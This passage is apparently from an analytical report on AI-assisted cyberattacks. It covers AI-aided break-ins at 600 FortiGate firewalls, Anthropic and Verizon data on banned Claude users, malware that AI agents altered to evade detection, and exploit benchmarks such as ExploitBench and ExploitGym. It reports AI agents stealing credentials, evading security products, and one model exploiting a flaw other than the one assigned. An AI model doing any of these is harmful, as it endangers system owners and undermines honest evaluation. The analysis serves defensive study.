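The attackers described so far used AI mainly to exploit software flaws. Others use it to exploit unsafe settings or carry out published techniques, attacks that software updates usually don't prevent. In early 2026, an attacker used AI to help break into more than 600 firewalls by trying common passwords. Most of the evidence that attackers use AI for published techniques comes from accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models.

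### Weaknesses without a patch

Publishing a fix for a flaw starts a race between attackers and the owners who have to install it. But attackers can use an unsafe setting, such as an exposed control panel, from the day it appears until someone corrects it, so there is no patch gap or time to exploit to measure. AI can still help attackers check more systems and get further inside each one.

A server's version number can reveal a missing patch but not a weak password, so an attacker has to find a weak password by trying to log in. If the login works, the attacker doesn't need to write an exploit.

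A published technique often isn't tied to a particular system, because it relies on things legitimate users also do, such as logging in remotely. Networks differ in how much each account can do and in how likely someone is to notice an intruder using it.

Intruders are hard to notice because they can look like ordinary administrators. Security specialists call using tools already in the victim's environment "living off the land", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Verizon found that attackers seem to rely less on well-known hacking tools, which defenders now block more effectively, and more on the desktop-sharing programs and private network connections that employees use. Stolen credentials played a part in 36% of the breaches it studied, including many that began in another way. The security company CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in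 2025 involved no malicious software, according to TechBriefly (2026). Software that only looks for malicious files would miss such intrusions. CrowdStrike's figure continues an older trend towards stolen credentials, so it isn't evidence of AI use.

### Break-ins at 600 firewalls

FortiGate firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group after money, got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026.

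AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the management login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. They could have fixed all of this themselves, so the break-ins count as matching known weaknesses to exposed systems, even though no patch would have prevented them. The figure of 600 is the number of devices, not victims. Some groups of firewalls seem to have belonged to one large organisation, or to a company that manages networks for others.

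The firewalls' settings files contained more passwords and a description of the network behind each device. In several organisations, the attacker used these to take over the system that controls all Windows accounts, and copied complete databases of credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, and AWS thinks this may have been preparation for ransomware.

Once inside, the attacker tried known flaws in other products and mostly failed. Some targets had the patch, some had closed the necessary connection, and some ran an operating system that the flaw didn't affect. The attacker couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim. With the same AI services, the attacker therefore did well against weak passwords but badly against software flaws. That difference may already be smaller, as the PaperCut attacker had used AI to develop a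 working exploit by the end of August.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and concludes that AI took the place of a larger and more skilled team. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts, plan attacks and report on progress. In one case, they gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

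This conclusion is more convincing for the work inside the networks than for the break-ins. Attackers were trying common passwords automatically long before language models, and a simple script can try them on thousands of devices. Sorting the settings of hundreds of firewalls and planning a route through each network take much more work, and an unskilled person would have struggled to do it alone. But AWS couldn't compare this attacker with a similar one who didn't use AI, so it can't say how many of the 600 break-ins depended on AI.

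The attacker also relied on common tools that professional testers use, so finding one on a network is weak evidence of an attack. AWS advises defenders to look instead for unusual behaviour, such as odd patterns of remote logins.

### What banned attackers asked Claude for

For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic sorted their activity by the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, counting a technique whether an attacker asked Claude to write code for it or had Claude carry it out. The median attacker used Claude for about 15 techniques, and a few used it for 40 or 50.

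Of the 837 observations about getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's own data has barely changed in recent years, so AI help with a technique doesn't necessarily make it work more often. Verizon suggests that AI lets weaker groups write a competent message in the victim's language, but this may not be enough to fool more organisations. Verizon is more worried about vulnerabilities, because their share of breaches was already rising.

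Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for rare techniques. For each technique, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that use it. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of what Verizon observed was rare, which it defined as having at most one example in the catalogue.

Descriptions differ on what the 2.5% is a share of: "AI-assisted malware observations" in Verizon's summary, "the techniques observed" in the main text of its report, and "AI-assisted actions" in TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The total is 9,897, which can't be a number of different techniques, because ATT&CK has only about 700 for business networks, including sub-techniques. The total presumably counts each technique once for every attacker who used Claude for it.

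On that reading, fewer than 250 of the 9,897 observations involved a rare technique. This is a share of observations, not of attackers, attacks or breaches. If each rare observation came from a different attacker, almost a third of the 793 attackers could have tried something rare at least once. The total of 9,897 may also be incomplete. Anthropic's slightly larger dataset has 13,873 observations for 832 accounts, or about 17 per account compared with Verizon's 12. The reason for the difference is unclear.

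A "rare" technique also isn't necessarily new. Anthropic fitted everything into ATT&CK, a list of techniques that have already been described, so the study couldn't measure how often attackers invented one. The technique also doesn't identify the weakness, since exploiting a flaw in a public website is the same technique whether the flaw is five years old or still unknown to the software's maker. An attacker who used Claude to discover a zero-day could therefore fall within the familiar 97.5%. The study is good evidence that attackers mostly wanted help with familiar kinds of action, but it doesn't show whether they were matching known flaws or discovering new ones.

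### Techniques that defenders know how to detect

Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up "techniques defenders already know how to detect". On this view, organisations need their existing defences to work faster, rather than a new kind of defence. Verizon adds that its assessment "might be obsolete" by the time it is published, because AI is changing so fast.

Even if AI doesn't improve, a technique that defenders as a group know how to detect may still work against a school or small company that has nobody watching its network. Verizon describes a "security poverty line", below which organisations can't afford adequate protection, and expects cheaper attacks to widen the gap between those above and below it.

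Attackers also use AI to avoid detection. In Anthropic's longer analysis of banned accounts, 84% had used Claude for some form of this. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious programs. If a product recognised a program, the agents altered the program until it was no longer detected.

Disguising a program is an old technique, and Verizon's measure would count it as common. But security products often detect it by recognising particular programs, and the group had automated changing them. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could "in theory" now do this faster than defenders add new detections. If it is right, a well-known technique can still get past the products meant to stop it. Detection based on behaviour should work better against disguised programs, since they still have to do something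 suspicious to be useful to an attacker.

### Number of techniques or coordination?

The longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts over the year to March 2026. The median number of techniques was 16. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm.

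The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Almost all of this increase must have been in the medium category, because fewer than 1% of the attackers in Verizon's version of the data were rated high or critical. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Guru and colleagues designed the score to show defenders which cases deserve attention, so a higher score doesn't mean that an attack is more likely to succeed. Because they add the three parts instead of multiplying them, an attacker who has written working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore shows that Anthropic found more worrying activity, not that attackers did more damage.

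Changes in what attackers asked for provide some support that doesn't depend on the score. Between the two halves of the year, use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Both suggest that attackers were using AI later in their attacks, after getting in. But only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, compared with 560 (67%) that used it to write malware.

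The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

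The attacker with the maximum score of 100, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several attackers rated low-risk. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how it coordinated the steps. The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the model carry out a step, read the result and choose the next one. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. ATT&CK has no category for this kind of coordination, so Verizon's count of rare techniques couldn't have shown it.

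The evidence against counting techniques comes from all 832 accounts, but the evidence for coordination comes largely from this one group. The group also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have raised its score for harm however it organised the work. Rating coordination separately for every account would have shown whether it predicts harm in general, but Guru and colleagues didn't do this. The idea is still plausible, because in the PaperCut campaign too, AI seems to have been most useful for connecting one step to the next across hundreds of victims.

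### Attackers missing from the data

Both studies cover only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude and who left enough detail for it to classify their techniques, so they may miss careful attackers altogether. They would also miss anyone who relied on a DeepSeek model, as the PaperCut attacker did. Someone who divided the work between several AI services, like the FortiGate attacker, would appear to use fewer techniques than they did.

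Anthropic also devised the risk score itself, and Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, though removing that grade left the ranking of the accounts almost unchanged. A larger problem is that the score and the findings partly overlap. Attackers who used Claude to move through a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for everyone, but someone working inside a real victim's network would get more points for possible harm anyway.

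The data are also old by AI standards. TechTarget notes that Verizon's findings predate the news about Claude Mythos. Anthropic's longer analysis ends in March 2026 and covers models generally available at the time.

Anthropic's September report extends the record to August 2026. It finds that attackers still relied on stolen credentials, exposed services and unpatched devices, and that no attack depended on an "entirely novel technique". But the attacks took less time and labor. Some break-ins took two to three hours, and individuals handled dozens of victims at once. One attacker went from a single stolen developer's key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they are weak evidence about typical attackers. But this selection makes the lack of new techniques more convincing, since one would expect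 to find such techniques in the most novel cases.

In that report, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. A French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, to break into at least four sites. Both cases involved discovering new flaws, although exploiting a flaw is a familiar technique. Verizon's conclusion about techniques had thus held up until August, but it doesn't mean that attackers use AI only for known weaknesses. None of these cases involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, so the report doesn't show what attackers would do with them.

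Later cases suggest that attackers with autonomous agents still target credentials. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described an attack by a criminal's system of several agents. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent seeking its Amazon cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An agent with a working credential can log in as a legitimate user even when the system is fully patched.

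## How can this ability be measured?

Tests of models and statistics on attacks can each partly show how good AI is at matching known weaknesses to unpatched systems, or how common its use has become. A test shows what a model can do with a flaw in a laboratory, even if no attacker ever uses the model that way. Attack statistics show how soon and how often attackers use published flaws, but they can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting reported cases doesn't measure either AI's ability or how common its use is, because investigators mostly see careless attackers.

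### ExploitBench

Many tests count a crash as success, which hides how far a model got towards a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores the steps in between. It uses 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the fix, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action.

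Models are scored on 16 achievements, arranged in five ascending tiers. The table shows, for three of the models, how many of the 41 flaws each model reached a given tier on in at least one of three attempts.

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
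| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a flaw in the engine from exposing the rest of the program's memory. GPT-5.5 would have scored almost three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview on a crash-only test, but it couldn't finish a single exploit under these conditions. It finished one when running in OpenAI's Codex. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 for all 123 attempts. This works out to about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited.

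A conventional program grades each exploit over three rounds, using secret values that change between rounds, and the exploit has to work in all three. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it. An exploit that works only some of the time also earns no credit, although an attacker might still find it useful.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Several of the same researchers had also built CyberGym, where the task ends once the model makes the program crash. In ExploitGym, the model receives an input that already triggers the flaw, along with a description and the source code, and has to turn that input into an exploit. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

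To succeed, the model has to run unauthorized code and use it to fetch a secret. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the intended flaw. Human experts reviewed 58 of these cases. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58, and another agreed on 56.

With the software's standard defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Because the defences stopped most of the exploits, a score from this test means little unless it is reported with the setting used.

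Scores have risen a good deal since those first results, which came out in May 2026. OpenAI published this comparison in September:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

The ExploitGym figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

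These percentages are not directly comparable with the May results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines its ExploitBench score as the average share of the ladder that a model climbed, using the best of five attempts. A model could score 78.5% with full control on far fewer than 78.5% of the flaws. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and removed the time limit. Astra completed 42.4% of them, or about 370, while Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks from the earlier set with a two-hour limit. The comparison with Sol is fairer because OpenAI tested both models in the same way.

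The highest possible score on ExploitGym is also unknown, because nobody has a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Astra's score of 42.4% could therefore be closer to the maximum than it appears.

The top score on ExploitBench reached the maximum less than four months after the test's release. Epoch AI attributes some of the early confusion about Mythos Preview to earlier tests on which several models were already close to the maximum, and OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench because scores had become similarly high. A test that every strong model passes can still show that an ability exists, but not how fast it is growing.

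### Which steps do the tests cover?

An attacker has to know about a weakness, identify a system that has it, and exploit it there. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test only the third step. They choose the flaw, describe it, and supply software known to have it. The conditions are also easy. In ExploitGym, for example, the model can reset the target after a failed attempt, whereas a real server might crash and alert its owner.

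It made sense to test exploitation first, because it used to be the slow step. But as exploits become easier to write, the other two steps account for more of the remaining work, and the tests barely measure them.

Other tests cover slightly more of this ability. When CVE-Bench is run without its descriptions, the model has to find the weakness itself, but the application is certain to have one. Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware come closer to measuring the full ability, but someone has still chosen the system in advance. None of these tests gives a model many systems, most of them patched, and scores how well it picks out the vulnerable ones.

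Results that the researchers set aside may contain some evidence about identification. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. In the other 159 cases across both models, the agents obtained the secret another way. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and report that the agents most often came across a more useful flaw close to the intended one, and sometimes gave up on the intended flaw and searched elsewhere. They add that agents may already know of flaws in old software versions. Using such a flaw would be matching rather than discovery, but the researchers don't count the two separately.

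OpenAI describes a clear case from ExploitBench. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw that the old copy of the engine also had and used it to take control. OpenAI presents this as a reason to distrust the score, which is right if the aim is to measure exploit writing. As a sign of matching, though, it is more interesting than an ordinary success, because the model, without being told to look for one, picked a known weakness that fitted the system.

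ExploitGym's judge would have rejected Astra's attempt. It also rejects attempts that only reproduce a known public exploit. Both rules make sense in a test of exploit writing, but real attackers reuse public exploits whenever they can, so the test leaves out the easiest way to use a known weakness.

### What else can distort a score

As with CVE-Bench, answers in the training data are a problem for ExploitBench, because people have written publicly about how to exploit the flaws it includes. The changing secret values stop a model from copying an address, but it could still remember a method. Lee and Brumley saw agents apply general techniques rather than repeat a known exploit, though they don't claim to have ruled out memorization in every case.

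To check this, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%. Memory may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the newer test is also harder. It counts only full control gained through the specified flaw, it includes official releases of Chrome as well as the engine alone, and some of its flaws may not allow full control. The scoring probably differs too. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score must be some kind of average rather than a count of flaws exploited, and an average is stricter than the best of five attempts.

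Sol scored 5.5% on the same 20 flaws. OpenAI says the 300-turn limit lowered this score and reports 11.5% for a run in which Sol hit fewer limits. Astra's score is therefore either seven times Sol's or a little over three times, depending on which run is used.

How researchers prompt a model can matter just as much. Lee and Brumley repeated their test with reminders to the model to submit its work or carry on. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. So a low score can come from a poor fit between the model and the test software.

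Refusals also lower scores. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even though OpenAI had switched off its filters for the study. GPT-5.5 scored 120 with the filters off and zero with the normal filters on, which blocked 88% of its attempts before it had taken any action. The unfiltered score measures what the model can do, while the filtered score measures what an ordinary customer could get from it with a plain request. For a model whose weights are public, the unfiltered score is the better guide, since users can run the model without the provider's filters.

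Models sometimes stop early for reasons other than refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and gave up. This is a weakness in writing exploits, but correctly deciding to drop a target is useful in matching, and neither test gives credit for it.

The tests also have no active defenders to watch for the attack, cut off the connection or install the patch halfway through. Lee and Brumley say they don't grade whether an exploit evades security products or still works when the exact version is uncertain, and they warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks. One set of Irregular's results, which OpenAI published, suggests how much this could matter. In a series of short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting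 flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion.

Finally, ExploitBench and ExploitGym compare models only with one another. Neither includes an ordinary vulnerability scanner, which would not belong in a test of exploit writing. But a test of matching would need a scanner to show what AI adds to existing tools.

### Why most matches can be wrong

A test in which every target is vulnerable can't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when few systems have the flaw. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 systems have a flaw, and a check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The check would flag 4,750 vulnerable systems and 9,950 that don't have the flaw.

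| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the flaw | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Doesn't have the flaw | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 14,700 matches are correct, so the check's precision is 32%. Precision is low because 199 systems lack the flaw for every one that has it, so even a small error rate among them produces more false matches than there are correct ones.

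The same check would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the systems were vulnerable, because it would flag 95 of every 100 vulnerable systems and one of every 100 others. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of vulnerable systems in the test is also reported.

Precision matters to owners because staff have to look into each match. If each one takes half an hour, the 9,950 false matches take almost 5,000 hours, about three years' work for one person, and delay work on the real ones. Staff who find that two out of three warnings are wrong may also start to ignore them, which would make the check much less useful even though it catches 95% of the flaws.

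Reducing false alarms raises precision far more here than catching the last few vulnerable systems. If the check caught all 5,000, its precision would rise only from 32% to 33%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other systems instead of 1%, precision would rise to 83%. Narrowing the search has a similar effect. If only 50,000 of the systems run the product and the owners have a reliable list of them, checking just those gives 4,750 true matches and 450 false ones, a precision of 91%.

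Besides precision, owners need to know how many vulnerable systems a check misses. On a network with 5,000 vulnerable systems, a check that flagged only the ten most obvious could be right every time and still miss 4,990. Misses are hard to count on a real network because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerable systems.

An attacker can tolerate more errors of both kinds. Missing 250 systems matters little to someone who has 4,750 others to attack, and a false match may result only in a failed attempt. A score can therefore be high enough for an attack but too low for deciding what to repair.

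### Time to exploit

Mandiant, which Google owns, publishes the best-known measure outside the laboratory, the average time to exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018. According to AlgeriaTech News, the average had fallen to minus one day by 2024 and to minus seven in 2025, when the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

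The average time from patch to exploitation includes attacks made before the patch, so it does not directly measure how fast attackers now match published flaws to unpatched systems. Those early attacks normally use zero-days, which skill at matching cannot produce. If attackers exploited every patched flaw the moment its fix came out, the average for those flaws would be zero, and only zero-days could bring it lower.

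The average can be misleading. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They first use seven of them ten days after the patch and the other three, which are zero-days, 50 days before it. The average time from patch to first use is minus eight days. The next year, they first use seven flaws 20 days after the patch and three zero-days 75 days before it. The average falls to minus 8.5 days, so attackers appear to have become faster, although their matching takes twice as long.

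Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* takes the average of minus seven to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is true of many flaws, but the average doesn't show that it is true of most. In the example, only three flaws in ten were zero-days. VulnCheck's figure of 29% for 2025 similarly means that attackers were first seen using about 71% of known exploited vulnerabilities after the day of publication.

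The average also depends on which attacks investigators see and how far back they can trace them. Google Cloud reports that espionage groups favour routers and other network equipment, which usually lacks the monitoring software that would record an intrusion. If investigators get better at finding old traces on these devices, they will date the first attacks earlier, and the average will fall even if attackers behave no differently.

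The method of counting also makes a large difference. An AlgeriaTech News article gives a mean time to exploit of 44 days for 2025, then cites Mandiant's figure of minus seven days without explaining the difference. The two figures presumably come from different sets of flaws or different starting points. Depending on which figure is used, a reader could conclude that owners have six weeks to patch or no time at all.

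Even an accurate time-to-exploit average covers only the first attack on each flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, before there was a patch. Help Net Security reports that three more groups exploited it after the patches came out in late July. A measure of matching should count those three, because they used a known weakness against systems that could have been patched. The average includes the flaw once, as a zero-day, and leaves out the three later groups.

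### Listing dates, publication days and forecasts

The security company Rapid7 tracks a different interval, from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. Both dates are public, so anyone can check the calculation. But CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, so the interval includes the time it takes someone to notice and report the attack. If CISA had heard sooner about the attacks on the PaperCut flaw of 2023, the interval would have been shorter even if the attackers had acted no faster.

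Zero-days also distort this measure. If attackers are already using a flaw when the software's maker announces it, CISA can list it almost immediately. A year with many such flaws would have a short average lag, regardless of how quickly attackers began using other flaws after they were patched.

A few extreme cases can't skew VulnCheck's share, because an attack a year before publication counts the same as one the day before. But the share can't isolate matching, because it groups attacks on the day of publication with earlier ones. This mattered little when exploits took weeks to write, but an attack on the first day could now come from someone who started with the advisory that morning. Investigators would need to know the hour of both the attack and the publication to tell which came first.

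The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day. Attackers use only a few per cent of even the critical flaws, so owners can save a great deal of work by starting with those that have a high score. However, the score doesn't take into account the particular systems an owner runs. The owner still has to find out which machines have the flaw, and a flaw with a low score can be urgent on a server that anyone can reach.

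EPSS bases its predictions on past attacks, so its errors could help show whether AI is changing which flaws attackers choose. If EPSS gives each of 10,000 flaws a 1% chance of attack in the next month, about 100 should be attacked. If 300 are, and the excess is mostly in rare software, that would support the idea that attackers are using neglected flaws because exploits have become easier to produce. It wouldn't be proof, because adding sensors would also increase the number of attempts detected, and a detected attempt may not have succeeded.

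### Measures that would isolate matching

A better statistic would leave out every flaw that attackers used before a fix was available. For the rest, it would measure the time to attack from when owners could install the fix, which for cohttp was six days after the fix became public. It would also use the same follow-up period for every flaw. Otherwise, an average calculated in January for the previous year's flaws will include the quick attacks but miss the slow ones that haven't happened yet, so attacks will always look fastest in the newest year.

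Investigators should also record the age of the flaw used in every attack, not just in the first attack on each flaw. For the 2026 PaperCut campaign, the record would include the Windows flaws from 2021 as well as the new ones in PaperCut. If AI mainly helps attackers find old, forgotten weaknesses, the typical age of the flaws in use could rise while the time to the first attack stayed the same. If it mainly helps them write exploits from new patches, the typical age should fall. The average time to exploit would show only the second effect.

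To attribute a change to AI, researchers also need to know which attackers used it. They rarely do, so they have to make the comparison in laboratory tests. A suitable test would use a copy of an organisation's network with perhaps a thousand systems. Most would be patched, including some where the supplier had fixed the flaw without changing the version number. The rest would have old flaws, flaws newer than the model's training data, or unsafe settings. The model would have to report which systems were vulnerable and to what, and researchers would check its report against the known answers.

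An ordinary scanner should get the same access to the same network, and so should a scanner whose results a model then reviews. The combination is probably the most realistic option, since few owners would stop using a scanner that already works. In the example of a million systems, suppose a model reviews the scanner's 14,700 matches, keeps 95% of the true ones and removes 90% of the false ones. About 4,510 true and 995 false matches remain, so precision rises from 32% to 82%. But the model also removes about 240 true matches, which almost doubles the number of vulnerable systems that the owner doesn't know about.

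## Do defenders gain more from it than attackers?

Better matching shows system owners where fixes are missing, which should help those who can install them within days. Owners who can't act that quickly may be worse off, because attackers will find and use the same weaknesses sooner.

### The case for each side

Defenders start with better information. They can log in to their own machines and read the versions and settings, while an outsider has to infer these from how the systems respond. Defenders also don't need a working exploit once the maker has released a fix. Mythos Preview gained full control of a computer through only eight of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested, whereas an owner could have closed all 21 with ordinary updates. An owner whose machines update automatically doesn't need to know which flaws each update fixes.

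Attackers need only one opening, so a company that closes 99% of its 1,000 openings may still be breached through one of the remaining ten. Attackers can also give up on an organisation that resists and try the next, and they don't need anyone's approval. The PaperCut attacker reached a first victim in under four hours, while the browser replacement that Dissanayake and colleagues followed was still held up after two months because a price quote hadn't been approved.

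Failed attempts do carry a risk for attackers, because each one may alert the defenders. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for the research centre CSET, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled this for phishing. In their model, the attacker wants at least one employee to click before anyone reports a message. With a 3% click rate and typical rates of reporting, the best plan is to send 26 messages, which succeeds 28% of the time. If AI writes messages good enough for a 30% click rate, sending nine messages succeeds 84% of the time. But if automatic detection also improves enough to catch a quarter of the messages, the attacker's best chance falls back to 28%.

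The same reasoning should apply to failed exploits within a single organisation. It applies less when an attacker targets hundreds of organisations, because an alarm at one protects the others only if they hear about it in time.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which summarises an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defence probably has more to gain from automation, and that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective. It is about states that seek strategic gains without going to war. Criminals who make a little money from each of many victims, however, can profit from efficiency alone.

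### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model of cyberattacks covers undiscovered flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

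A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it drops to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of them.

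The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe also relaxed these assumptions and found the same basic pattern. The defender did better when both sides tended to find the same flaws, which could happen if both use similar AI models.

A more important assumption here is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Real flaws often remain usable for months after that, and attackers use matching to find systems that still have them. The model also has only one round, so it can't represent a delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere.

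The formula still works for known weaknesses if N is the number of openings in an organisation's systems, A is the number the attacker checks and D is the number the organisation has closed. An organisation that uses AI to close nearly all of its openings ends up safer, even if attackers check everything. But if it has ten openings and two are on machines that nobody can patch, an attacker who checks all ten will always find those two. New openings also appear as makers and researchers publish more flaws, so the organisation has to keep closing them to stay in the same position.

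### The race between exploits and patches

Lohn and Jackson modelled the delay directly, treating each flaw as a race in which the maker writes a patch and owners install it, while attackers write an exploit. They assumed that attackers can spread a finished exploit with no meaningful delay, and took the other delays from older studies. About 80% of flaws had a patch by the time they became public. Half had an exploit within 50 days. After 100 days, only about half of all machines had patches against half of the flaws.

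They then changed one delay at a time and counted the computers still vulnerable to a flaw that attackers had an exploit for.

| Change | Exposed computers on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Owners install patches five times faster | About one-fifth as many |
| Makers write patches instantly | About 20% fewer |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% more |
| Makers and attackers both write instantly | 30% more |

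Lohn and Jackson write that exposure would decrease by "400 percent", which is literally impossible, so they presumably mean that it would fall to a fifth. The results for instant exploits apply to flaws that had no patch ready when they became public.

Equal progress in writing code therefore favours attackers in this model, because owners still take a long time to install patches. Instant exploits were a hypothetical extreme in 2022, but in 2026 Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, so the assumption is now close to reality for some flaws. The installation data come from a 2015 study and probably overstate the delay, because automatic updates have become more common since. Lohn and Jackson call the models highly uncertain and think they are mainly useful for making people state their assumptions.

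### How much faster patching would help

A simpler calculation shows how the two speeds interact. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 43 days, leaving 50% open after 43 days and 25% after 86. Verizon's median time for organisations to completely fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue is 43 days, which isn't quite the same measure but gives a realistic scale.

If attackers get an exploit on day 30, 62% of the systems are still unpatched. These systems stay unpatched for another 62 days on average, which is longer than 43 days because some owners take far longer than the rest. Systems that already have the patch count as zero days of exposure, so the average across all systems is 62% of 62 days, or 38 days.

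The last column of the table assumes instead that 10% of the systems never get the patch, and counts only the first year after its release.

| Half patched every | Exploit ready | Still open at that point | Average exposure | Average exposure if 10% never get the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | Day 30 | 62% | 38 days | 68 days |
| 43 days | Day 1 | 98% | 61 days | 91 days |
| 21.5 days | Day 1 | 97% | 30 days | 63 days |

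When attackers exploit a weakness one day after its patch is released instead of 30, average exposure rises from 38 to 61 days. If owners then patch twice as fast, it falls to 30 days, below the original 38. Patching half of the remaining systems every 27 days would be enough to bring it back to 38. Attackers have almost nothing left to gain from more speed, because an exploit on the day of the patch would add only one more day of exposure and an earlier attack would need a zero-day.

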